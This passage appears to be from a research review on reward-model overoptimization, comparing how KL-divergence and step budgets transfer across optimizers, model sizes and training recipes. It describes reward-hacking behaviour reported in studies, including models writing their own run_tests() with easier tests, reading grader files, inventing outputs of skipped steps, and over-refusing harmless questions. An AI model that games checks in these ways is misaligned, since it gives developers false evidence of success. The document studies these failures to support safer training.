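Neither comparison works for very small budgets. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. With the coefficients for the weaker proxy, it would put PPO ahead of best-of-n below about 0.1 nats, which is an artefact of the logarithm. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

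Collecting new labels during training should also move the peak. If the developer retrains the proxy on fresh comparisons in $k$ equally spaced rounds and the coefficients don't change between rounds, the PPO formula gains a term $\beta_{\text{PPO}}\,d\log k$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $k$ times the original $d$, or $k^2$ times the original KL, so two rounds would allow four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues derived the extra term but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds get short enough.

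### Using one method's budget for the other

For safety, setting the divergence limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. In the table's first column, a developer who calibrated on PPO would set a limit of 20.1 nats. The best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of −0.43 at that divergence, well below the starting policy. If the developer instead calibrated on best-of-n and stopped PPO at 4 nats, PPO would reach a gold reward of 0.72, compared with 0.90 at its peak.

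The best-of-n figure is theoretical, because reaching 20.1 nats takes about 1.4 billion draws per prompt. In practice, the compute required would make a developer stop sampling long before reaching the budget. This compute limit, rather than the budget, would then be the developer's protection, and it would be lost with a method that needs less compute but gains as much proxy reward per nat as best-of-n.

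Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods search. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while PPO builds each update on the last one, so changes that don't affect the reward can accumulate. They conclude that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between algorithms. Within one algorithm, they found it much more reliable, with smooth trends across proxy sizes and nearly the same peak for the two policy sizes they tried.

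The gap may be wider than they reported, because they calculated best-of-n's divergence with the usual formula, which gives only an upper bound. If the true divergence was lower, best-of-n made its gains with even less of it. Aminian and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which best-of-n often had a better win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at a given divergence. That supports the claim about gains, but a win rate at moderate divergence doesn't show the divergence at which either method starts to do harm.

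### Proxy score as a common measure

If divergence includes wasted movement, policies can instead be compared by the proxy score they have reached. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. Early on, PPO still had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to predict a PPO run would therefore overestimate the gold score at first and underestimate its peak.

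A limit on the proxy score is easy to apply because the training run already records that score. However, the limit is specific to one proxy, since reward models use arbitrary scales. Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale each reward model's scores before comparing them.

Which proxy is best can also depend on the optimizer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training. As in the five-output example, best-of-n uses only the ranking, while the other method also responds to the size of the scores. Testing several proxies with best-of-n therefore may not identify the best one for a PPO run, let alone the right stopping point.

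### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty made both the divergence and the gold score level off earlier in training, but when plotted against divergence, the gold scores from all the runs followed the same curve. Adding a penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, so they left it out of most of their PPO runs.

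This is the two-speed example from the start of the report, now in a real training run. A penalty changes how fast PPO moves and where it ends up, but a divergence budget calibrated at one penalty strength would have worked at another.

A proxy-score budget would have done worse here. At the same divergence, PPO with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no better gold score. Two runs with equal proxy scores could therefore have different gold scores, depending on their penalties. Proxy score was the better common measure for comparing best-of-n with PPO, but divergence was better for comparing PPO runs with different penalties, so neither worked for both comparisons.

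By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to get there. If that is right, changing the penalty strength would require measuring the peak again. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. They also found that PPO's built-in clipping led to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why. It is safer to check whether a budget carries over between penalty strengths in a given training setup than to assume that it does.

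### Newer models and closely related methods

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with much larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, the idealized form of KL-penalized training.

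Under both methods, the best gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the researchers' theory predicts. This curve explained 99 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy under either method, and 97 percent for the largest. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the curve still explained around 95 percent for both methods.

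That result helps predict how high the peak will be, but it doesn't show whether the two methods peak at the same divergence, which the researchers didn't compare. They also didn't train a policy, and instead approximated tilting by reweighting 8,192 existing responses per prompt. A reweighted policy can't diverge from uniform sampling over those responses by more than $\log 8{,}192$, about 9 nats, and it can't use an exploit that never appeared among them. PPO and GRPO have neither limit, and Aouad and colleagues name policy training as a next step.

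*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares two trained policies. Its method, KLQ, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each possible next token, after subtracting the KL penalty. KLQ then uses these predictions to exponentially tilt the base policy's probability for each token, whereas PPO adjusts the policy directly. Brown and colleagues prove that idealized KLQ updates are nonetheless the same as those of a modified PPO.

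They trained one-billion-parameter models with both methods, on summarizing Reddit posts and answering in dialogues, and varied the penalty strength to get policies at different distances from the base. The curves of reward against divergence were very similar, and most of the differences looked like noise. Both methods gained about the same proxy reward per nat, which suggests that a budget could transfer between them.

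The reward in those curves, however, is the proxy's score. The experiment had no gold model, so it can't show where true reward peaked for either method, or whether it peaked at all. In a small additional test, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, tended to prefer KLQ's answers to PPO's at every penalty strength on both tasks. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, and matched the methods by penalty strength, not measured divergence. The test is weak evidence that two optimizers can have matching proxy curves and still differ in quality.

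### Changing how the weights move

In the narrower machine-learning sense, an optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update across its directions. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) used both in GRPO training on mathematics problems, with 272 steps per run. They tested two models of their own with 1.2 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion.

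At the same learning rate, AdamW generally moved the policy farther from its starting point than Muon did. But Muon worked best at learning rates two to four times higher, and with each optimizer at its best rate, Muon moved both Qwen3 models farther. Which optimizer is "stronger" per step therefore depends on the learning rate, which developers tune separately for each. In these runs, the same limit of 272 steps allowed different amounts of divergence, but final accuracy was about the same. The smaller Qwen3 model went from 51 percent to 78 percent on a standard set of 500 problems with either optimizer.

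Divergence predicted one side effect, forgetting, better than the learning rate or the size of the weight change did. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to the training problems. For all four starting models, the method with the lower divergence at its chosen learning rate also had the better average score on these benchmarks, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. AdamW concentrated its weight changes in a few directions of each matrix, while Muon spread them over hundreds. These very different changes had similar side effects at similar divergences, which is encouraging for divergence budgets.

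Two things limit what this result shows. The reward came from checking final answers against known solutions, and the researchers didn't measure overoptimization. They also report "forward" KL, which usually means averaging over the starting policy's outputs instead of the new policy's, and which is much less sensitive to new exploits. In the two-speed example, the divergence is 2.76 nats when the exploit reaches half of all outputs, but the forward KL is only 0.69 nats.

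Evolution strategies differ more from standard training because they don't compute gradients. The method adds random noise to the weights of several copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the original toward the ones that did well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared this with GRPO on a four-billion-parameter model, without a KL penalty. Both methods raised accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 20.5 percent to about 75 percent. Measured on Countdown prompts, the policy had moved 0.21 nats with evolution strategies and 0.38 with GRPO.

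Evolution strategies often caused more drift than GRPO on other prompts, although they look gentler by that measure. When the researchers then trained the same models on mathematics, answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO. After four rounds of training on different tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3 percent with GRPO. With evolution strategies, drift on other tasks was on average 53 percent as large as drift on the task being trained, though this figure varied a lot between runs. With GRPO, it was 23 percent as large.

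KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it, and developers usually measure it on the training prompts. Two optimizers can have the same KL on those prompts even if only one of them changes the model's behaviour on other prompts. A KL budget meant to work across optimizers should therefore also be measured on prompts from outside the training task.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that evolution strategies exploit a bad proxy less than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably. The researchers attribute this to evolution strategies rewarding many slightly different models instead of one, so an exploit that works only with very particular weights earns little. That is plausible, but another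 possible reason is that the models moved less. According to Hoy and colleagues, the earlier work also found much lower KL with evolution strategies when it trained models to be concise. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing exploit rates at equal divergence.

### Following the gradient of the reward itself

PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all treat the reward as a black box that returns a score. When the reward comes from a neural network and the output is an image, an optimizer can instead compute how each pixel should change to raise the score, and pass that gradient back through the image generator to update its weights. DRaFT and ReFL do this to fine-tune diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. These methods don't have to find exploits by chance, because the gradient points toward whatever raises the score, including changes that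 no person would call an improvement. The approach doesn't carry over directly to language models because text consists of discrete tokens.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to score well with a model that predicts how beautiful people will find a picture. They also measured how varied the pictures were and used other reward models, trained on human preferences, to check how well the pictures matched their prompts. DRaFT and ReFL reached high beauty scores, but prompt matching and variety fell sharply as their scores rose. DDPO, which applies PPO to diffusion models, never reached comparable beauty scores, and its pictures also quickly lost variety.

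These comparisons are at equal proxy score, not equal KL, so they don't show how to convert one optimizer's divergence budget into another's. They do test whether proxy score works as a common measure. The clearest result comes from an experiment that limited the number of queries to the beauty model. The table gives averages over three runs. SEIKO passes the reward gradient back through the generation process, and SQDF is Kang and colleagues' own method. SEIKO, SQDF, and the PPO baseline all include a KL penalty.

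| Method | Beauty score (the target) | Match with prompt | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF have almost the same beauty score, but only SQDF's pictures still match their prompts. Both methods use the reward's gradient, so that alone can't fully explain the difference. SQDF applies the gradient to one denoising step at a time and gives less weight to the early steps, where its estimate of the final picture is poor. Removing that weighting raised the final beauty score but significantly reduced prompt matching and variety. PPO with a penalty did badly on prompt matching even at a much lower beauty score, so avoiding the reward's gradient doesn't guarantee good prompt matching.

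The prompt-matching score comes from a learned model, and the researchers were testing their own method against competitors. Still, the gap between −1.69 and 1.14 is several times the variation between runs. A developer who calibrated a beauty-score limit of 7.9 on SQDF would have received no warning when SEIKO reached 7.80.

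## Experiments: larger and more capable policies under the same budget

Developers often work out a training recipe on a small model, where runs take less compute, and then use it on a large one with the same algorithm and proxy. Results from experiments that change only the policy in this way have been mixed. In some, larger policies overoptimized at the same divergence as smaller ones. In others, they overoptimized less, or switched abruptly to a strategy that the smaller policies never used.

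### Two policy sizes, one reward model

In the most direct test, Gao and colleagues optimized GPT-3 policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold score was also nearly the same, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

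For best-of-n, this means a limit on the number of draws would have transferred, since the usual formula for its divergence depends only on $n$. In the PPO runs, the larger policy had a lower divergence than the smaller one after the same number of steps. A step budget set on the smaller policy would therefore have stopped the larger one before its peak, which loses some improvement but does no harm.

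As a possible explanation, Gao and colleagues suggest that training with a KL penalty resembles Bayesian updating from the base policy, so a larger policy may simply model the human demonstrations more accurately. If so, the 6-billion-parameter policy was a better starting point but not a stronger optimizer.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites this result to justify its choice of policy. But two policy sizes are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues say that a trend might appear with more. They also think their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models that are.

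A newer experiment also found little effect of size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When a stronger model did the marking, the share for the smallest policy stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The quality of the proxy therefore mattered much more than a fourfold difference in policy size. However, equal exploitation rates don't show that true reward peaked at the same step or divergence.

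### The cars that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a much less reassuring pattern. They trained small neural networks from scratch, rather than language models, in four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine flawed proxies in total. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, and measured how true reward changed.

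| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best-known case is the blocked on-ramp that Laidlaw and colleagues also describe, where average speed is the proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp, which raised average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. The behavior switched abruptly from merging to stopping above a certain network size.

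The pandemic agent made a similar switch. Its proxy left out political cost, and the larger network imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues argue that the public might not have accepted restrictions that early. The insulin case is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. This counts as a failure only because the chosen true reward was the cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment.

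Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size, and the effects sometimes differed. With an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training did. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more precisely, its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same. A proxy-score limit set on an agent with coarse controls would not have detected that drop.

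The experiments didn't measure KL divergence from a base policy, so we can't tell whether a divergence budget would have prevented the switch to blocking the ramp. A related test was discouraging. It measured how far other policies' action choices were from those of a trusted policy with acceptable results, to check whether the problematic policies were farther away. By average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, a random problematic policy was farther away than a random acceptable one 53 percent of the time for the average-speed proxy and 45 percent for the pandemic proxy, which is no better than chance. The same measure reached 89 percent for another traffic proxy.

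Measuring how much the distance varied within an episode worked better in the two hard cases, reaching 71 and 88 percent. The harmful differences may have been concentrated in a few moments, where an average would hide them. These percentages come from only 23 traffic policies and 13 pandemic policies.

### Larger models that overoptimized less

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that larger models did better. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. DPO always rewards widening the gap between the better and the worse answer in a pair, IPO targets a gap of fixed size, and SLiC stops rewarding a wider gap once it is big enough. They tried seven penalty strengths with each method and used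 GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

At the same penalty strength, the smallest model moved much farther from its starting point than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. But with weak penalties, even the largest models did best after about a quarter of the training data, and their win rates then fell as divergence grew. A limit of one pass through the data was therefore far too loose.

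This result is compatible with the finding that policy size doesn't matter, because the two experiments changed different things. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model for both policies. In DPO and its relatives, the policy's own probabilities define the reward, so a larger policy also brings a better proxy, and Gao and colleagues had already found that better proxies reduce overoptimization. Among the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained, the smallest model's implicit reward depended much more on answer length than the larger models' did, which suggests a cruder proxy. Their result is encouraging for scaling up DPO, but it provides little evidence about a larger policy optimized against a fixed proxy.

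Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used the same three model sizes and the same task, but with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In most of their runs, they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness in the model's outputs. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every bonus strength they tried, and halving the learning rate didn't help. It collapsed at divergences similar to those the other two models tolerated. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model was stable even at ten times the learning rate and diverged only slightly.

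They conclude that KL budgets are "inherently model-dependent". They ran each setting only once and acknowledge that the odd result for the middle size could be chance. Each size may also have had its own reward model, since they describe a standard procedure in which the reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. If the pattern is real, it is worse for developers than a steady trend would be, because a developer who tested only the smallest and largest models would wrongly expect the middle one to fall between them.

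They also tried and failed to reproduce the results of the chi-squared method that Huang, Zhan and colleagues had tested on the same kind of summarization task, which weakens some earlier evidence for chi-squared penalties.

### Exploit rates by model

Experiments published in 2026 mostly measure how often a model exploits its proxy, not where true reward peaks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, including some questions the models should refuse for safety reasons. One reward checked only the structure of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so models learned to refuse harmless questions. A much larger model classed 42.6 percent of outputs as reward hacking for the 2-billion-parameter policy, 33.2 percent at 4 billion, 19.1 percent at 8 billion and 18.3 percent at 32 billion.

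Despite the apparent steady improvement, 54.9 percent of the largest policy's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding a keyword comparison with a reference answer to the reward reduced the hacking rate at 32 billion parameters to 11.9 percent, and the answers then improved on average.

Yao and colleagues also found that the safest algorithm depends on the size of the model. They created an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, and trained with GRPO and two of its relatives, RLOO and DAPO. With 2 billion parameters, DAPO had a hacking rate of 67 percent, about the same as RLOO and well above GRPO. With 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest rate of the three, at 45.5 percent. GRPO's good results may be partly due to slow learning, since it gained reward more slowly than the other two in the runs with the smallest model. Determining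 whether GRPO resists hacking or only learns slowly would require comparing the algorithms at equal reward or equal divergence.

*Countdown-Code*, which uses programming puzzles that models can solve or cheat on, at first seems to show the opposite. Of its eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which cheated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B went on to cheat 80 to 90 percent of the time during reinforcement learning. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

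A follow-up experiment showed that small models could cheat too. When Llama-3.2-3B instead learned from 2,000 solutions, 100 of which were cheats, its cheating rate reached about 80 percent, even though it had seen fewer cheating examples than before, because they made up a larger share of the data. Size alone doesn't explain the differences among the larger models either, since Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero after the same preparation as the two Qwen models. The researchers also updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but trained only a small set of added weights in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones, so their comparison of sizes is also a comparison of training methods.

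In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 finished models, all since superseded, on multi-step work with tools, such as analysing logs or speeding up code. Each task could be solved honestly, but also offered shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the output of a skipped step. The exploit rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ability to do the tasks hardly predicted the exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on similar shares of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but o3 used exploits 11.8 percent of the time.

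Training history made a bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. Thaman points out that the two models differ in their whole post-training process, so reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap. The benchmark also can't show how a stopping budget transfers, because it measures models after their developers trained them for different lengths of time on different rewards.

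*SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, found a clearer benefit from capability. Nearly all the agents did well on the tests they could see. Even the strongest models scored lower on hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for models with better general knowledge.

### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies didn't hold the budget fixed, and they meant different things by a more capable policy.

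| Study | What made policies more capable | Same proxy for every policy? | Compared at equal KL? | Effect of more capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 to 6 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Peak at almost the same KL |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Yes | No | Same rise in exploitation |
| Pan and colleagues | Larger networks, longer training, finer control, better observations | Yes | No | Often lower true reward, sometimes abruptly |
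| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | No | Partly; they matched penalty strength | Less overoptimization |
| Çağatan and Akgün | 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Possibly not | Roughly | No steady trend |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion parameters | Yes | No | Fewer exploits |

Only Gao and colleagues compared true reward at equal divergence while using the same proxy for every policy. Their result is therefore the best evidence that a KL budget can transfer to a larger policy. However, the larger policy was only five times the size of the smaller one, and neither could deliberately manipulate the proxy, so the result may not apply to policies that can.

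Much of the remaining conflict depends on whether the smaller policy could already use the exploit. Every model that Yao and colleagues trained could refuse a question, so a larger model gained no new way to cheat. It was, however, better at answering honestly. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, only larger networks blocked the ramp.

A made-up example shows how both effects can arise from the same process. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and every exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* proved that ideal KL-penalized training then leaves the exploits' share of accepted answers unchanged. If a small model solves a problem honestly 5 percent of the time and exploits the checker 1 percent of the time, exploits make up 17 percent of its accepted answers. If a larger model solves the problem honestly 40 percent of the time and still exploits the checker 1 percent of the time, the share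 falls to 2.4 percent. But if the larger model exploits the checker 10 percent of the time, the share rises to 20 percent. More capability helps when honest skill grows by a larger factor than skill at the exploit.

Two experiments support this account by making honest work harder or less rewarding. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied small models that switched from hacking to honest solutions during training, then went back to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which found fewer correct solutions, still returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Thaman made tasks harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, which raised the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent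 for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, although the smallest of these increases could be chance. So a larger policy may look safe on the calibration problems but exploit the proxy on harder ones.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions bigger policies as one way to reduce overoptimization, because they can gain more reward at a small KL distance. This helps only if the extra reward doesn't come from exploits.

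### Extrapolating from weaker policies

A developer could test several small policies and extrapolate to larger ones if true reward declined smoothly with size, but an abrupt drop rules this out because the small policies may show no sign of the strategy that takes over. Pan and colleagues draw this conclusion about forecasting from trends in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, applies it to training time too. If a little extra training can produce a new capability, tests on earlier checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model.

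Behaviour can change abruptly even when skill changes gradually. Suppose an exploit needs five steps in a row: finding the grader, reading it, spotting a flaw, writing code to use the flaw, and avoiding anything that would break the tests. If a policy gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the exploit is p⁵.

| Success rate per step | Exploit's base probability | Chance that a group of 16 outputs contains it | KL needed to make it half of all outputs |
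|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 5.06 nats |
| 30% | 0.24% | 4% | 2.32 nats |
| 50% | 3.1% | 40% | 1.06 nats |
| 80% | 33% | 99.8% | 0.06 nats |

As the success rate rises from 30 to 50 percent, the exploit goes from rare to frequent in the outputs sampled during training. A limit of 2 nats keeps the exploit below half of all outputs for a policy at 30 percent, but not for one at 50 percent. The worst-case formula is correct for both policies, but it depends on the exploit's base probability, which a developer has to measure again for each new base policy. In this example the check needs few samples, because 100 outputs from the policy at 50 percent would include the exploit at least once 96 percent of the time. The check works only if somebody recognizes the exploit and the exploit is already this common before training.

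There may also be signs of a change in behaviour before it happens. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with GRPO against tests that had three known loopholes, and noticed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. At regular points in the training of a 14-billion-parameter model, they showed the current checkpoint a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one really solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Some checkpoints cheated less than 5 percent of the time but answered all three questions well for many of the solutions. Twenty steps after these checkpoints, the model was cheating 37 percent of the time on average, compared with 5 percent after checkpoints that had cheated as rarely but answered poorly.

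This is encouraging for monitoring, but it depended on knowing the loopholes in advance. It also shows that a low exploit rate reveals little about the policy from which a new training run starts. Beigi and colleagues defined sustained cheating as a rate of at least 25 percent at two checks in a row, a lower threshold than the 50 percent that Deng and colleagues use. The original model took 164 steps to reach it. They then trained a checkpoint that had learned to cheat for 80 steps on complete tests without the loopholes, until it cheated only 3 percent of the time. When they brought back the flawed tests, cheating returned to 25 percent in 22 steps. A 100-step budget that was safe for the original model would have been more than four times too long for this one.

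## Training records: when exploits take over, counted in steps

A step budget can fail even when the model, algorithm and loophole stay the same. The best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order and settings such as the learning rate.

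In 305 of the runs, the prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model could write its own version with easier tests, and the reward system would run it. In the other 20 runs, the task was to write minimal code that passed a few visible examples, so a model could hard-code the answers to those examples. Either way, passing the weak check earned the same reward as solving the problem. An output with a rigged test function counted as a hack even if its solution was correct. Hacking onset, the point where half of the outputs are hacks, therefore shows when cheating became common, which may not be when true reward began to fall.

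### How much identical runs differ

For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with different random seeds. They randomly split the ten runs into two groups of five, 100 times, and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. For one prompt order, the error was 45 percent.

The typical error is probably a little higher than the average. The one recipe with a lower learning rate has an error of exactly zero, most likely because few of its runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues recorded runs that never reached onset as reaching it on the last step, so the two groups agreed automatically. The other seven recipes have an average error of 27 percent.

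The median is also a poor budget, because half of the runs will have passed onset by then. Deng and colleagues suggest the more conservative 20th percentile, since four runs in five reach onset later. But with five runs, an estimate of that percentile depends mostly on the earliest one or two.

### What moves onset

Sampling more outputs per prompt can make onset occur after fewer steps, but going from 16 to 64 also quadruples the outputs in each step, so onset may not occur after fewer total outputs. Onset also depended on the learning rate and, to a surprising degree, on the order of the prompts.

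Deng and colleagues compared eight orders of the same problems. The four baselines were a random order, the most hackable problems first, the most hackable last, and the easiest first. They designed the other four by hand and selected them using a simulator. On average, hacking took over after 96.6 percent more steps with the selected orders than with the baselines. The gain over a random order alone could be larger or smaller, because the baselines include orders that nobody would choose for safety. The selected orders also produced more correct, honest solutions before hacking took over, a relative increase of 4.7 percent.

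Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. This seems at first to conflict with *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on a very similar test-overwriting task. They replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. Only 60 percent of runs then learned to hack, compared with 100 percent on the hard problems, and hacking started about 70 steps later.

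The two results are consistent if correct solutions have to compete with exploits throughout training. An easy-first order uses up the easy problems early and leaves the hard ones, where correct solutions are rare, for the end. Wong and colleagues' easier dataset kept supplying correct solutions the whole time.

They also extended the runs on easier data from 400 to 800 steps, to check whether that data had only delayed hacking. Hacking and performance on test problems changed little, which suggests that the 400-step limit wasn't what had prevented hacking in these runs. They lacked the resources to extend their other runs, so there is no such check for the harder data.

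Exploits can also take over sooner when the intended task is too easy. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts that had to follow rules such as using no commas. It was not told that including the word "silver" earned a bonus. When it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained "silver" after 38 steps. Reaching that share took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model always satisfied, and 77 steps when it got partial credit for seven rules and still had room to improve.

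Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between the two rewards. If every text scores the same on the visible task, only the hidden word makes one text score higher than another, so training reinforces it. A new rule against words containing the letter "v" made things worse, even though "silver" breaks it, because the rule also made the visible task harder. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

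### Translating a step count with a simulator

Even if onset depends on so many settings, a developer might be able to convert a step count from one recipe to another. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, for this purpose. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of correct, hacking and other outputs.

1. Pick the problems that the recipe would use at that step, and draw outputs for them at random from the current probabilities.
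2. Compare each output's reward with the average for its problem, as GRPO does.
3. Use the results to shift the log-odds of correct and hacking outputs on every problem, including those not in the batch.

The third step matters because all problems share the same model weights, so rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The simulator estimates the strength of these effects from real runs and scales the shifts to match the new recipe's learning rate.

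The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. They sampled the larger model's outputs before training but gave the simulator no data from its training runs. The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

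An error of 11.3 percent is about as low as anyone could expect. The five runs used for scoring are noisy, so even a prediction equal to the typical onset across all ten runs would miss the median of those five by roughly 12 percent. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours altogether, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49.

The simulator's advantage over five real runs nearly disappears when the budget is cautious. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the 20th percentile with a loss that penalizes predicting onset too late four times as heavily as too early. The simulator's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs, and it did much worse than the real runs on the recipe with 32 outputs per prompt.

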